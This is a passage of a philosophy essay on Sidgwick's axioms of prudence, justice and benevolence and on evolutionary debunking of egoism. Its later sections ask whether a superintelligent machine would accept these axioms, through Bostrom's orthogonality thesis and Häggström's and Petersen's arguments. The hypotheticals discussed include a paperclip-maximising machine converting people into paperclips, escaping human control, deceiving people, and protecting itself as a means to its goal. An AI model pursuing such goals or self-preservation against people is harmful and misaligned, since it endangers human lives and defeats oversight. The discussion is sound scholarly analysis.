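4. So we have good reason to distrust the intuition behind egoism, and no such reason to distrust the intuition behind benevolence.
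5. So benevolence is what reason requires when the two conflict.

This gives Sidgwick a way to resolve the conflict between self-interest and duty without relying on a God who rewards duty. It is also a reply to Anna's last defence on the train, that the headache is hers. She feels strongly that this matters, but she would feel that even if it gave her no extra reason. Her headache still counts for 1 unit, as anyone's would, and cannot outweigh Ben's 8. If she keeps the tablet, she is relying on a conviction that she has reason to distrust.

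Parents can still have reason to look after their own children first. Sidgwick denied that it was self-evident that we owe them more than we owe other people whose happiness depends equally on us. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree, and they deny that a strong feeling that we have this greater obligation proves that we do. But they allow that some other argument might justify it. A utilitarian could argue, for instance, that children do better when particular adults are responsible for them.

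### The three axioms taken separately

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the axiom of benevolence meets all three conditions, and that no reason for partiality remains to outweigh it. The axiom does not specify what a person's good consists in, and Guy Kahane later argued in *Evolution and impartiality* that the case against partiality also threatens our conviction that suffering is bad.

The axiom of justice should survive the evolutionary argument for much the same reason as benevolence does, if the ability to recognise arbitrary distinctions belongs to reason. Justice looks more vulnerable because Singer gives an evolutionary explanation of fairness, but he explains only a readiness to return favours and to punish those who do not. That gives a monkey no reason to be fair to another monkey it will never meet again. The axiom applies to everyone, including those who can neither repay nor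 retaliate, and it follows from refusing to treat people differently without a relevant difference between them.

Prudence is a harder case, because caring about the future is plainly useful. People who stored food for the winter left more descendants than those who did not. If egoism is discredited because self-concern helped our ancestors survive, prudence may seem to be discredited for the same reason.

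But the axiom of prudence is only the claim that the date of a good is no reason to care about it more or less, and selection does not obviously explain belief in that claim. Selection would favour concern for the future in proportion to its effect on reproduction. Few of our ancestors reached eighty, and those who did had usually stopped having children long before. A tendency to take care of oneself at thirty would therefore spread more easily than an equal concern for oneself at eighty. Selection can explain why Anna cares about next winter, but not why she would think that her old age matters just as much. Similarly, it can explain her concern for a nephew, but not an equal concern for Ben.

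Schultz reports that in their book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer still side with the philosophers who call it irrational to discount the future merely because it is the future. They can do so consistently because benevolence already requires equal concern for all times. A person who gives equal weight to all good, her own included, must give good fifty years from now the same weight as good this year.

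Rejecting egoism means rejecting only the claim that the good in question must be one's own. Anna should still care about herself at eighty as much as about herself today, but no more than she cares about Ben at eighty.

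## 2012–2025: Replies to the evolutionary argument

Critics soon replied to de Lazari-Radek and Singer. In December 2012, the philosophy blog PEA Soup hosted a discussion of their paper. Crisp introduced the discussion and argued that they had explained the wrong belief.

### Whether selection explains egoism

As Crisp points out, we should expect selection to produce not egoism but a strong concern for oneself and one's relatives, with some bias towards oneself. In a footnote to *Evolution and impartiality*, Guy Kahane makes the same objection by separating three beliefs:

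- I have a reason to promote my own good.
- I have more reason to promote my own good and my family's than a stranger's.
- I have reason to promote only my own good.

Selection plausibly explains why people put themselves and their families first, and why they think they have a reason to promote their own good. Defenders of benevolence also accept that reason, since each person's good is part of everyone's. But Kahane doubts that selection explains egoism. A thoroughly selfish person would have done badly in the small communities where our ancestors lived, even if he tried to hide his selfishness. If anything, selection may explain why most people reject egoism.

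The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not lay down his life for his brother, but would for two brothers or eight cousins. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) note that saving that many relatives would only offset the loss of his own genes, so a man whose sole rule was to propagate his genes would die only for at least three brothers or nine cousins. An egoist who did not care about his cousins would not die for any number of them. Singer and de Lazari-Radek therefore grant that egoism is not the principle natural selection would favour.

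But they deny that egoism and benevolence are equally far from that principle. Someone who stays alive can have more children and help the ones she has, so looking after herself usually helps her to reproduce. The main exceptions are when her interests conflict with those of her relatives. Helping strangers at her own expense hardly ever helps her to reproduce.

The objection helps Anna less than it helps egoism. Selection doesn't explain the egoist's belief that Ben's migraine gives Anna no reason at all, but she can defend keeping the tablet without that belief. She needs to believe only that she has an extra reason to relieve her own headache, and the evolutionary argument was aimed at that belief too.

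Crisp also offers the egoist a comparison with arithmetic. Our ancestors benefited from being able to add, and this does not make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek had already answered a version of this argument. They argued that ancestors who got their sums wrong would have gained nothing from their mathematical ability, whereas a belief in favouring oneself could have been just as useful if it were false.

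### Kahane's dilemma

In his main argument, Kahane grants that selection explains partiality but not belief in benevolence, and argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer still cannot establish their conclusion.

The axiom of benevolence requires Anna to give Ben's good as much weight as her own, but it does not specify what his good consists in. To apply it to his migraine, she must also believe that the migraine is bad for him. Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree that the axiom leaves this open, and in 2016 they therefore corrected a sentence in their book that said benevolence requires concern for all sentient beings. They now say that if autonomous action by moral agents were the only good, the axiom would require concern only for moral agents.

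Of all our beliefs about value, the belief that pain is bad may be the easiest to explain by selection. Kahane quotes Street, who asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed the feeling of its own bones breaking. So this belief fails the same condition that de Lazari-Radek and Singer used against egoism, and they face a dilemma:

- If such an explanation discredits a belief, we must give up the belief that pain is bad as well as partiality. Anna should then give Ben's good equal weight, but she has no grounds for thinking that the tablet would do him any good.
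- If we can keep the belief that pain is bad despite its evolutionary explanation, we can keep partiality in the same way.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer said in 2012 that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, none of them is worse off than the others, and one may still be true. Kahane replies with the example of a cult whose members disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because they were brainwashed. They should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than go back to arguing about why he is.

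A few theories of well-being might survive the evolutionary argument because believing them would not have helped anyone to reproduce. Kahane mentions the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation, or of celibate communion with God. A utilitarian could try to maximise one of these, but hardly any would want to, especially Singer, whose best-known arguments assume that suffering is bad.

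### The escape routes

De Lazari-Radek and Singer might deny that selection explains the belief that pain is bad. Kahane thinks this hopeless, especially for anyone who says that selection explains partiality. A tendency to put oneself first affects behaviour only when combined with some view of what is good for oneself, so an ancestor with no attitude to pain or death would have gained little from it. Selection must therefore have favoured self-concern together with beliefs about well-being, and the argument against egoism already relies on this.

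Another possibility is that reason independently confirms what selection led us to believe. It would then be a lucky coincidence that the useful belief about pain is also true, and Kahane takes Parfit to endorse this view. But Anna can claim that reason also confirms her special concern for herself. If someone objects that this concern is only a product of evolution, she can say the same about the belief that pain is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could try to show by reflection alone that only the belief about pain survives scrutiny, but if they succeeded, they would not need the evolutionary argument.

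The philosopher Knut Skarsaune offers a less direct defence. If pain is bad, then selection led us to a true belief by making us averse to pain, even though the belief's truth played no part in the process. This helps only if we may assume from the start that pain is bad. That assumption may be legitimate, since we also cannot show that our eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what we see. But if we may start from our firmest convictions about value, a mother may start from her conviction that she has special reason to care for her child, and say that selection led her to a truth as well.

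The remaining option is to give up moral realism. If pain is bad because of our attitudes to it, the evolutionary origin of those attitudes doesn't undermine the belief that it is bad. But the same reasoning protects partiality, and benevolence becomes hard to defend because most people's attitudes are partial. Kahane thinks we must therefore choose between the badness of pain and the combination of realism and benevolence. He suspects that even de Lazari-Radek and Singer might prefer to keep the badness of pain. He advises utilitarians to stop using evolutionary arguments and defend their view in some other way.

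### Whether we can feel that pain is bad

Ben may think he doesn't need any of these defences, because he can tell that his migraine is bad just by having it. Kahane answers that this way of knowing would be very different from the general capacity to reason on which de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely. It also assumes that pain is bad because of how it feels. Kahane finds that plausible, but many philosophers reject it, including Sidgwick on a common reading.

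His more serious objection is that knowing what a pain is like is different from knowing that it is bad. Ben can know what his migraine is like by introspection. But for a realist like Singer, the badness of pain is presumably a necessary truth, and it is hard to see how anyone could discover one by attending to a feeling. Selection would also have given Ben a strong tendency to believe, whenever he is in pain, that pain is bad, so his certainty may come from that tendency.

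If introspection did reveal that pain is bad, however, appealing to it would be a better reply to the dilemma than the others, because a defender of partiality could not simply copy it. Anna may feel that her headache is bad, but feeling it gives her no reason to think that it matters more than an equally painful headache of Ben's.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, instead challenges the evolutionary explanation that Kahane took for granted. An animal that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid it, and would gain little by also believing that pain is bad. The belief might even harm the animal by making it seek immediate relief when it should be protecting its young. So selection probably favoured, at most, the hatred of pain, and the belief was a by-product.

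It may seem obvious why selection would favour hatred of pain: injuries hurt, so animals that hate pain avoid injuries. But Bramble asks why injuries hurt in the first place, and suggests the following history:

1. Early animals already hated pain, because pain is bad and they were somehow responding to its badness.
2. Injuries did not yet cause them pain.
3. Through random mutation, injuries became painful for some animals.
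4. These animals avoided injury because they hated pain, and so left more descendants.

On this account, selection explains why injuries hurt but not why we hate pain.

Bramble considers a rival account, on which animals' hatred of pain evolved together with their tendency to feel pain when injured. An animal that hated one feeling, and had that feeling whenever it was injured, would not need separate aversions to burns, cuts and falls. He concedes that this account would debunk the belief that pain is bad, but he finds it implausible. If the feeling existed only for animals to hate, any feeling would have worked equally well, yet pain seems worth hating. There are many things we don't want to happen but don't find aversive in the way we find pain aversive.

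This answer again depends on how pain seems to us, and an animal that evolved to avoid a feeling almost no matter what might well find that feeling worth avoiding. It is also unclear what pains the earliest animals had before injuries hurt, and how such simple creatures could respond to a truth about value. Bramble makes the evolutionary explanation less certain than Kahane thought, but his own evolutionary account is at least as speculative.

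### Deciding when pain may not matter

Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) argue in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* that even if someone becomes less confident that pain is bad because of the evolutionary argument, this often makes no difference to what she should do. Suppose Anna must decide who gets a painkiller, and she thinks pain probably is not bad. She should still consider what to do in case pain is bad. If it is not, it does not matter who gets the painkiller, so that possibility gives her no reason to choose either way.

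Their own example is about a villain who will electrocute two people unless you electrocute one. Suppose you are 70 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 30 per cent confident in a theory of rights that forbids harming one person to save two. Each theory gives the act it favours 25 points and the other act 5. If pain is not bad, both acts get 15 points on either theory. You multiply each score by your confidence in the views behind it, and add up the results:

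| Confidence that pain is bad | Electrocute one | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| 30% | 16.2 | 13.8 |

The gap shrinks as your confidence falls, but electrocuting one person still scores higher as long as you have any confidence that pain is bad. Mogensen and MacAskill think you should always have some, since nobody can be certain that a debunking argument is sound.

The result can change if one of the theories gives weight to something other than well-being. Suppose the theory of rights forbids electrocuting people without their consent even if it does them no harm, so that refusing scores 20 points to 10 on that theory when pain is not bad. If you are 90 per cent confident that pain is not bad, refusing scores higher overall, by 15.95 to 14.05. Similarly, if Anna has promised the tablet to Clare, the promise may still matter even if nobody's pain does.

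Mogensen and MacAskill show that benevolence can still guide action even if our beliefs about pain are debunked. They assume that evolution has made partial theories less credible than utilitarianism, so they do not answer Kahane's view that we may be able to keep both partiality and the belief that pain is bad.

### Hooker on families and rules

Kahane granted for the sake of argument that selection explains partiality. Hooker questions this in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), although he does not find egoism compelling. He argues that an evolutionary explanation has to compare one trait with another. Selection would favour egoistic behaviour over utilitarian behaviour, but not over a readiness to sacrifice oneself whenever doing so would leave more surviving descendants.

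Hooker gives the example of Jack, who is too old to father more children and can help his elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. His mother would benefit most, and he has made no relevant promises. Jack should help himself according to egoism and his mother according to common-sense morality. Selection would presumably favour helping his daughter, who is most likely to pass on his genes. Hooker concludes that evolution discredits neither egoism nor our ordinary duties to our families.

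Singer and de Lazari-Radek agree that selection does not readily explain the belief that Jack should help his mother. But benevolence would explain it, since she would benefit most. A better test of partiality would add the option of helping a stranger who would benefit even more. They suggest that if we still think Jack should help his mother, this may be because we learn our morality from parents and other elders, who have an interest in teaching us to look after them.

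Cultural explanations can also count against the axiom of benevolence. Hooker suggests that utilitarian intuitions may have spread because people associated them with a perfectly impartial and benevolent God. This is less plausible for the Buddhist thinkers whom de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite. Still, if natural selection does not explain a belief, it does not follow that reason does.

Hooker also asks what we should apply equal concern to. As a rule-utilitarian, he thinks an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose widespread acceptance would produce the most expected welfare, counting everyone equally. If those rules require Anna to keep her promise, she should save the tablet for Clare, who would gain 7, even though Ben would gain 8. De Lazari-Radek and Singer are act-utilitarians, so they think the right act is whichever does the most good. But they accept that people should normally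 follow good public rules, and that blaming someone for following the best decision procedure is unlikely to do any good. Hooker argues that if nobody should blame Anna for keeping her promise, we have strong reason to say she did nothing wrong.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that blaming someone is itself an act, which we should judge by its effects. A rich woman who gives away a tenth of her income may be giving less than she ought to. But if hardly anyone else gives even a hundredth, praising her may lead others to give more. They do accept one of Hooker's counterexamples to their earlier claim that people ought to feel guilty when they have done wrong. In it, a paralysed man realises on his deathbed that he has failed to do as much good as he could, and guilt would only make his last days worse.

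Hooker says that someone who would enjoy strawberry sorbet more than toffee has a decisive reason to choose strawberry, but does nothing morally wrong if she chooses toffee. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that choosing toffee is wrong, though "not very wrong", because it produces less pleasure. They admit that many people will find this absurd.

In the original case on the train, Anna has made no promise, and good public rules would presumably require people to relieve severe pain when they can do so with little sacrifice. Both kinds of utilitarian would therefore tell her to help Ben.

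### How far the evolutionary argument goes

By 2016, Singer and de Lazari-Radek were describing their argument against egoism as "persuasive but not decisive". They also withdrew their claim that any form of the dualism undermines morality. Crisp had described a version in which benevolence almost always wins, and self-interest wins only when benevolence would require a huge sacrifice to give trivial benefits to very many people who are already much better off than the person making it. They agreed that this version would do morality little harm, but asked why benevolence should have so much more weight if self-interest is also a genuine reason.

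Parfit had challenged them with an imagined shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger. You would live another 40 years and the stranger another 41, so saving yourself makes the outcome only slightly worse. Parfit thought that you would have only a weak moral reason to save the stranger but a strong self-interested reason to save yourself.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek object that this mixes two standpoints. From the impartial standpoint, the stranger's 41 years give a stronger reason than your 40. We therefore have to ask which standpoint is more likely to be rational, and they think the evolutionary argument and Parfit's own comparison between times and persons both favour the impartial one. The only support they find for the other is an appeal to the kind of intuition they have tried to discredit. They also suspect that some people agree with Parfit because they confuse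 what would move them with what they have reason to do.

This case is more modest than the one in their 2012 paper. Kahane's dilemma still threatens the part that relies on evolution, and Parfit no longer thought his comparison was decisive.

### Andes on reason and its causes

In *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, Andes (2019) argues that debunking arguments discredit both egoism and benevolence or neither, and so leave Sidgwick's dualism intact.

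Andes argues that benevolence is vulnerable too, drawing on Haidt's theory that moral judgements start as emotional reactions, which people then find reasons for. De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss cases like the incest story, but Andes says they do not consider this general theory. If the theory is true of benevolence, people who think they grasp the axiom by reason may only be justifying a feeling of sympathy.

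Mogensen and MacAskill offer a partial answer to worries of this kind. If people came to believe in benevolence by extending an evolved concern for their relatives and neighbours, ordinary partial morality is closer to that original concern. So if the concern's evolutionary origin is discrediting, partial morality should lose more credibility than benevolence. Benevolence could then be the more credible of the two, even though both are less credible than before.

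Andes relies more on the claim that debunking is irrelevant under the view of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer share with Sidgwick. On that view, what first caused us to believe a self-evident proposition does not matter. If this protects benevolence from debunking, it should also protect egoism, which seemed just as reasonable to Sidgwick on reflection.

However, Sidgwick warned about habit and strong feeling, so an evolutionary explanation is at least a reason to reflect again. An egoist may do so and still find his principle self-evident. De Lazari-Radek and Singer then need the condition they added to Sidgwick's tests to overrule him, and he can ask why he should accept it.

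### Crisp changes his mind

Crisp defended something like Sidgwick's dualism in *Reasons and the Good* (2006). In his 2025 paper, he still thinks egoism can resist the evolutionary argument as well as benevolence can, but he now has other doubts about the rationality of self-interest.

Crisp considers a choice between two acts that would cause the same injustice and differ in no relevant way except that one would produce more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that this is a reason to choose the happier outcome. In his view, people who object have almost certainly overlooked the words "other things being equal", which allow rights, desert or personal ties to outweigh happiness in other cases. In effect, he finds the weak reading of benevolence undeniable. On that reading, if Anna had no headache and no other use for her tablet, she would have a reason to give it to Ben rather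 than throw it out of the window.

Crisp is less confident about a choice that only determines whether the agent or another innocent person does better. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings are prepared to sacrifice value for no reason. On the other, they are entirely unselfish and will give up their own good for others, regardless of whose good it is. He finds the wasteful beings' rationality more open to doubt.

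The example counts against the egoist's claim that reason requires us to put ourselves first, because the unselfish beings do not seem irrational. But it does not show that reason forbids us to put ourselves first. To test that, we would need to consider a planet whose inhabitants give their own good some extra weight, and many people would find them rational too. A strict egoist may also reject Crisp's claim about happiness without overlooking anything, since he thinks other people's happiness gives him no reason to act.

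Crisp also thinks that egoism depends on a common-sense view of the self. He does not claim that Parfit's account of personal identity refutes egoism, since even if a person is only a connected series of experiences, an egoist can try to make his own series as good as possible and give equal weight to every part of it. But Crisp has become more sympathetic to a Buddhist view on which there is no lasting self. Once we have described all the moments of consciousness in the world, we may not need to add selves that have them. We can still say that the world would be better if it contained more well-being, but it is harder to say what would be good for me, unless "me" refers to something that lasts only a moment.

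The axiom of benevolence would also have to change. Sidgwick's axiom is about what each person ought to do, and Crisp accepts that in a world without selves, talk of actions and reasons would tend to give way to talk of better and worse events. He welcomes this because he has also come to think the idea of free will is incoherent. Instead of telling someone he has a reason to release a prisoner, we could say it would be better if the prisoner were no longer suffering. Anna could agree that it would be better if Ben's migraine stopped, but there would be no one the axiom required to stop it.

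Crisp then advises against relying on any of these conclusions. Philosophers who seem equally well placed to judge have always disagreed about ethics, and he thinks they should respond by suspending judgement. His own views will still seem true to him, but he thinks he should stop believing that they, rather than his opponents' views, are correct. He suggests that philosophers spend less time trying to persuade one another and more time studying the origins of morality and the causes of ethical disagreement.

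This is close to Sidgwick's fourth test, but it fits awkwardly with Crisp's claim that no reasonable person can deny the weak reading of benevolence. If he is right, no disagreement among equals requires him to suspend judgement about that reading. But if a competent egoist understands the weak reading and still denies it, Crisp should be neutral even about whether Anna has any reason to help Ben.

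None of these objections is aimed at the axiom of justice. Equal concern for all the times in a life is threatened mainly by Crisp's doubts about the self, since without a lasting self there may be no single life to which it could apply. The authors differ chiefly over benevolence and its rivals:

| Author | Benevolence | Egoism and partiality |
|---|---|---|
| Singer and de Lazari-Radek | Stands on the strong reading | Discredited, but not decisively |
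| Kahane | Evolution cannot support it without also discrediting the belief that pain is bad | Stand if that belief can be saved from the evolutionary argument |
| Bramble | Stands, with pain as something to prevent | Leaves the case against them in place |
| Hooker | Not debunked, but equal concern applies to the choice of rules | Not debunked, though he does not find egoism compelling |
| Mogensen and MacAskill | Can still guide action even if evolution weakens it | Partial theories lose more credibility than benevolence |
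| Andes | Stands or falls with egoism | Egoism stands or falls with benevolence |
| Crisp | Weak reading seems undeniable | Egoism seems less secure, but he suspends judgement between the main theories |

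## 2003–2026: Whether a superintelligent machine would have to accept the axioms

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think people came to believe in benevolence by reasoning. If so, creatures with a quite different history should be able to reach the same belief. Singer drew this conclusion in his 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, saying that aliens who could think at least as well as we can could discover the more abstract truths of ethics, as they could those of mathematics. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, suggested that the aliens would be hedonistic consequentialists, who judge acts only by the pleasure and pain they cause. Singer replied that this was a separate question. He expected only that they would see that our interests ought to get the same weight as their own similar interests, even though we belong to another species.

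Aliens who saw that the axioms are true might still harm us. Singer imagined an alien who sees the argument and answers that human flesh tastes so good that it will kill and eat us anyway. He said that aliens might not be purely rational, just as we are not. So he claims that the axioms are true and that good reasoners can see this, but not that seeing it moves every reasoner to act.

After the interview, Perry added that an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do whatever human minds can do, might arrive at moral truths as the aliens would if it were fully rational. He thought this could be evidence that Singer was right. He also wondered whether people could trust a machine that claimed to know moral truths, and what explanation would satisfy them. Perry's suggestion depends on the machine being fully rational, not just intelligent. On Singer's account, the alien who eats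 us is not fully rational, even though it was clever enough to travel between galaxies.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) had already argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we could infer very little about a machine's aims from its intelligence. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. A very intelligent machine might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi. In his best-known example, which dates from 2003, a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

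Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental rationality, and Sidgwick never claimed that skill at choosing means would lead anyone to the right ends. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays is irrational, since he only needs the man to be capable of planning flawlessly. One can therefore accept Bostrom's thesis and still agree with Singer that reason, in a fuller sense, reveals the axioms.

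Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if every fully rational agent would grasp certain moral facts, and even if nobody could fully grasp them without being moved to act on them. A machine might plan perfectly but lack some other ability it would need to grasp those facts. The thesis also doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs never motivate without a desire, because the machine's desire for paperclips might overpower any motive that its moral beliefs supplied. Bostrom concentrates on instrumental rationality because it matters most for predicting what a machine would do, and a machine with no wisdom could still have great power over the world.

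A critic may doubt that these abilities can be separated so easily. To outwit the human race, the machine would have to master mathematics, science and probably moral philosophy, which would help it deceive people. It would be strange if it never applied any of this knowledge to its own goal. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but many have thought about it and chosen other goals.

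This makes the paperclip machine seem less likely, but it doesn't show that good reasoning would change the machine's goal. Reasoning can expose a contradiction in what someone believes, but if several very different sets of values are consistent, the values a machine ends up with may depend on the ones it started with. The critic needs reasoning to also reveal that some consistent goals are not worth pursuing, as Sidgwick thought it did.

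In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He says Bostrom's version is false if taken literally, because a machine that wanted above all to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long. A goal could also be so complicated that the machine spent all its time checking what it was. Armstrong therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal of manageable complexity that does not refer to their own intelligence.

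The thesis is easiest to defend for a machine with a separate utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Its designers could replace a rule that counts paperclips with one that counts happy people without changing the planning system. Armstrong admits that many designs, including neural networks, have no such separate part. For these, he argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe there is some goal that a human society could not build an efficient machine to pursue, even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to succeed. They must also believe that the society could not pursue the goal efficiently itself. This is very hard to believe, given what people have managed to do for bad ends.

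Armstrong's argument is about which machines are possible, not which ones engineers will build. He thinks its main practical use is to warn engineers that they cannot rely on a machine's intelligence to give it good goals.

### Häggström's three requirements

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that people who fear the paperclip machine use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that a superintelligent machine would escape human control, they mean one that far exceeds humans in virtually every kind of thinking, but when they say that it could have any goal, they mean only that it would be good at choosing means. Müller and Cannon argued that ethics is one kind of thinking, so a machine that was better at it than any human would surely realise that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips.

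Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could reflect on its goal as well as we can, but would need some standard to judge it by. If it considers preserving ecosystems instead, it will still want paperclips while it decides, so it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result and usually keep the one it has. One exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first machine changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

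Facts about right and wrong might make no difference to such a machine. Häggström imagines one that wants only to win at the board game Go and learns that killing everybody would break one of the Ten Commandments, or would leave the world with less pleasure. It could accept both statements and still care only about winning at Go.

He admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes from the start that a machine can have a final goal that no moral discovery would change. That assumption would fail if three things were all true:

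1. (Realism) There are objective moral truths.
2. (Cognitivism) Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. (Internalism) Any sufficiently intelligent agent that learns them will act on them.

Philosophers often use the last two names for weaker views. Sidgwick, for example, claimed only that a rational being would feel some impulse to act, while Häggström's internalism requires an impulse strong enough to override competing desires. An impulse too weak to override a machine's desire for paperclips would not protect anyone. Häggström calls the combination of all three views the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but thinks nobody should give it a probability of zero.

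Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, examines what would follow if realism were true. A theorem is the same whether a human being, an extraterrestrial or a machine proves it, and if moral truths are like that, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and machines will agree about them. She also says that recognising an obligation is quite different from being compelled to fulfil it, since a free agent can do wrong. But she concludes that a machine would depart from human values only where those values were mistaken. This follows only if internalism is also true. Otherwise a machine could understand human values correctly and still act against them, as Singer's hungry alien does when it eats people.

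Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, takes another route, on which a machine becomes ethical by working out what its own goal is. The authors' positions compare as follows:

| Author | Are there moral truths? | Would a very intelligent agent learn them? | Would it act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Probably | Yes, if it can reason as we do | Not necessarily |
| Bostrom | Leaves this open | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
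| Müller and Cannon, as Häggström reads them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Häggström | Sceptical | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |
| Sekatskaya | Considers what follows if there are | A decent chance | It ought to, but could refuse |
| Petersen | Does not rely on them | It would learn what others want | Yes, if it has to learn its own goal |

A machine that met all three of Häggström's requirements could still be dangerous to us. He recalls Bostrom's point that if the true morality required us to produce as much pleasure as possible, the machine would have strong moral reasons to rearrange matter, including human brains, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine leaves the Milky Way to us and converts the other galaxies. The axiom of benevolence supports converting human brains only if one also holds that pleasure is the only good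 and that creating new beings to enjoy it can make up for killing existing ones.

### Petersen's machine that has to learn its goal

Petersen begins with the difficulty of telling a machine what to want. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves a lot undecided. Staples might count, and so might clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine had better leave some paper, and some people to clip it. Nobody could settle all these questions in advance, so the machine would have to work out the rest for itself. From here the argument goes roughly like this:

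1. A machine with a complicated final goal has to learn what the goal is.
2. It does this by looking for the version that fits best with its beliefs and its other aims.
3. The result has to fit with what it will want later, or it will work against itself.
4. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between its own future self and a separate successor. There is no sharp line between its past self and its predecessors either, and these include the people who designed it.
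5. Its designers carried on the aims of other people, so the machine has to take everyone's aims into account.
6. To form one coherent goal out of everyone's aims is to reason ethically.

An old objection to the argument is that if a machine corrects its final goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. Petersen answers that coherence can guide the correction without being a goal itself. He thinks people do something similar when they spend years finding out what they really want. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, comes to value warmth and cheer over money, and we think he has improved, not just changed.

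The fourth step takes up Nagel's and Parfit's comparison between times and persons. The usual reply is that a sacrifice for a stranger brings me no compensation. For a program that can run as two copies tomorrow, it is much less clear who receives the compensation. Petersen is right that this weakens the reply for software.

It does less to connect the machine with everyone else. Two copies of a program have the same goal because they inherited it, but the machine has no such link with Ben. It might study its designers' wishes to find out what they meant by "paperclip" without adopting all their other wishes. Petersen considers a mad scientist who builds the machine to take revenge on a former boss. He replies that she too carries on the aims of people before her. But she may have rejected those aims, and a machine that understood her perfectly would know that.

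Petersen does not think that coherence alone makes an agent ethical. He takes seriously Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering in the world as possible. He also concedes that his argument may not apply to a machine with a simple goal. If engineers could specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip exactly, the machine would have nothing to learn, and we would "still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He need not doubt any one step very much to reach that figure, since it is roughly the combined probability of six independent steps that are each 82 per cent likely.

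### Whether a coherent machine must be prudent

Petersen's third step takes coherence over time for granted, and it may seem that any agent with this kind of coherence must satisfy the axiom of prudence. A common kind of machine shows otherwise. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Its designers often make it multiply each future reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.99, and the program can have 1 unit of reward now or 2 units after 70 steps. The later reward is now worth

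2 × 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.99,

so the program takes the 1 unit. It would wait 68 steps for the 2 units, but not 69.

This program's preferences never change merely because time passes. If we move both rewards a thousand steps further off, their values shrink by the same factor, 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, and the smaller, earlier reward still has the higher value. So nobody can charge the program for switching back and forth, as someone could charge the person in Ahmed's argument. It also has no reason to restrict its later choices, because it will rank the remaining options the same way then as it does now. The program is coherent, yet it prefers 1 unit to 2 only because the 1 comes sooner, which the axiom of prudence forbids.

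The discount might instead reflect the chance that the program's run will end. Suppose that chance is 1 per cent at every step. The program then has about a 49.5 per cent chance of lasting 70 steps, so the expected value of the 2 units is again about 0.99. Sidgwick allowed people to discount for uncertainty, so a program that takes the 1 unit for this reason is prudent.

We cannot tell the two programs apart by watching this one choice, but we could by lowering the risk. If the chance of ending falls to half a per cent per step, the 2 units have an expected value of about 1.41, and a prudent program will wait for them once it learns of the change. A program with a fixed discount of 0.99 will keep taking the 1 unit.

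Engineers also have a mathematical reason to discount. A program that receives 1 unit at every step for ever has an infinite total, and so does a program that receives 2 units at every step, so their totals cannot show that the second does better. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. Comparing average reward per step also separates the programs without favouring earlier rewards, but then no single reward matters, since 1 unit now and 2 units later both add nothing to an average over infinitely many steps. Sidgwick did not have to deal with this problem, because a human life is finite.

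It is also doubtful whether the axiom applies to such a program. Prudence concerns the agent's own good, and a reward is only a number that guides learning. If nothing can go well or badly for the program, it has no good to spread over time, and its discounting is only analogous to breaking the axiom. The paperclip machine may not do even that. It could value a paperclip made in a thousand years as much as one made today, which would make it patient and more dangerous to us. It would also protect itself for as long as this served its goal, but only as a means, whereas an egoist looks after himself because his own good is his end. Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to protect themselves in this way, whatever their final goals, because an agent that still exists later can usually do more to achieve them.

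### Justice and benevolence without a contradiction

A machine could be in Anna's seat on the train, holding the last tablet. If its one final goal were to have as many tablets in stock as possible, it would keep the tablet even though it knew the tablet would do Ben 8 units of good.

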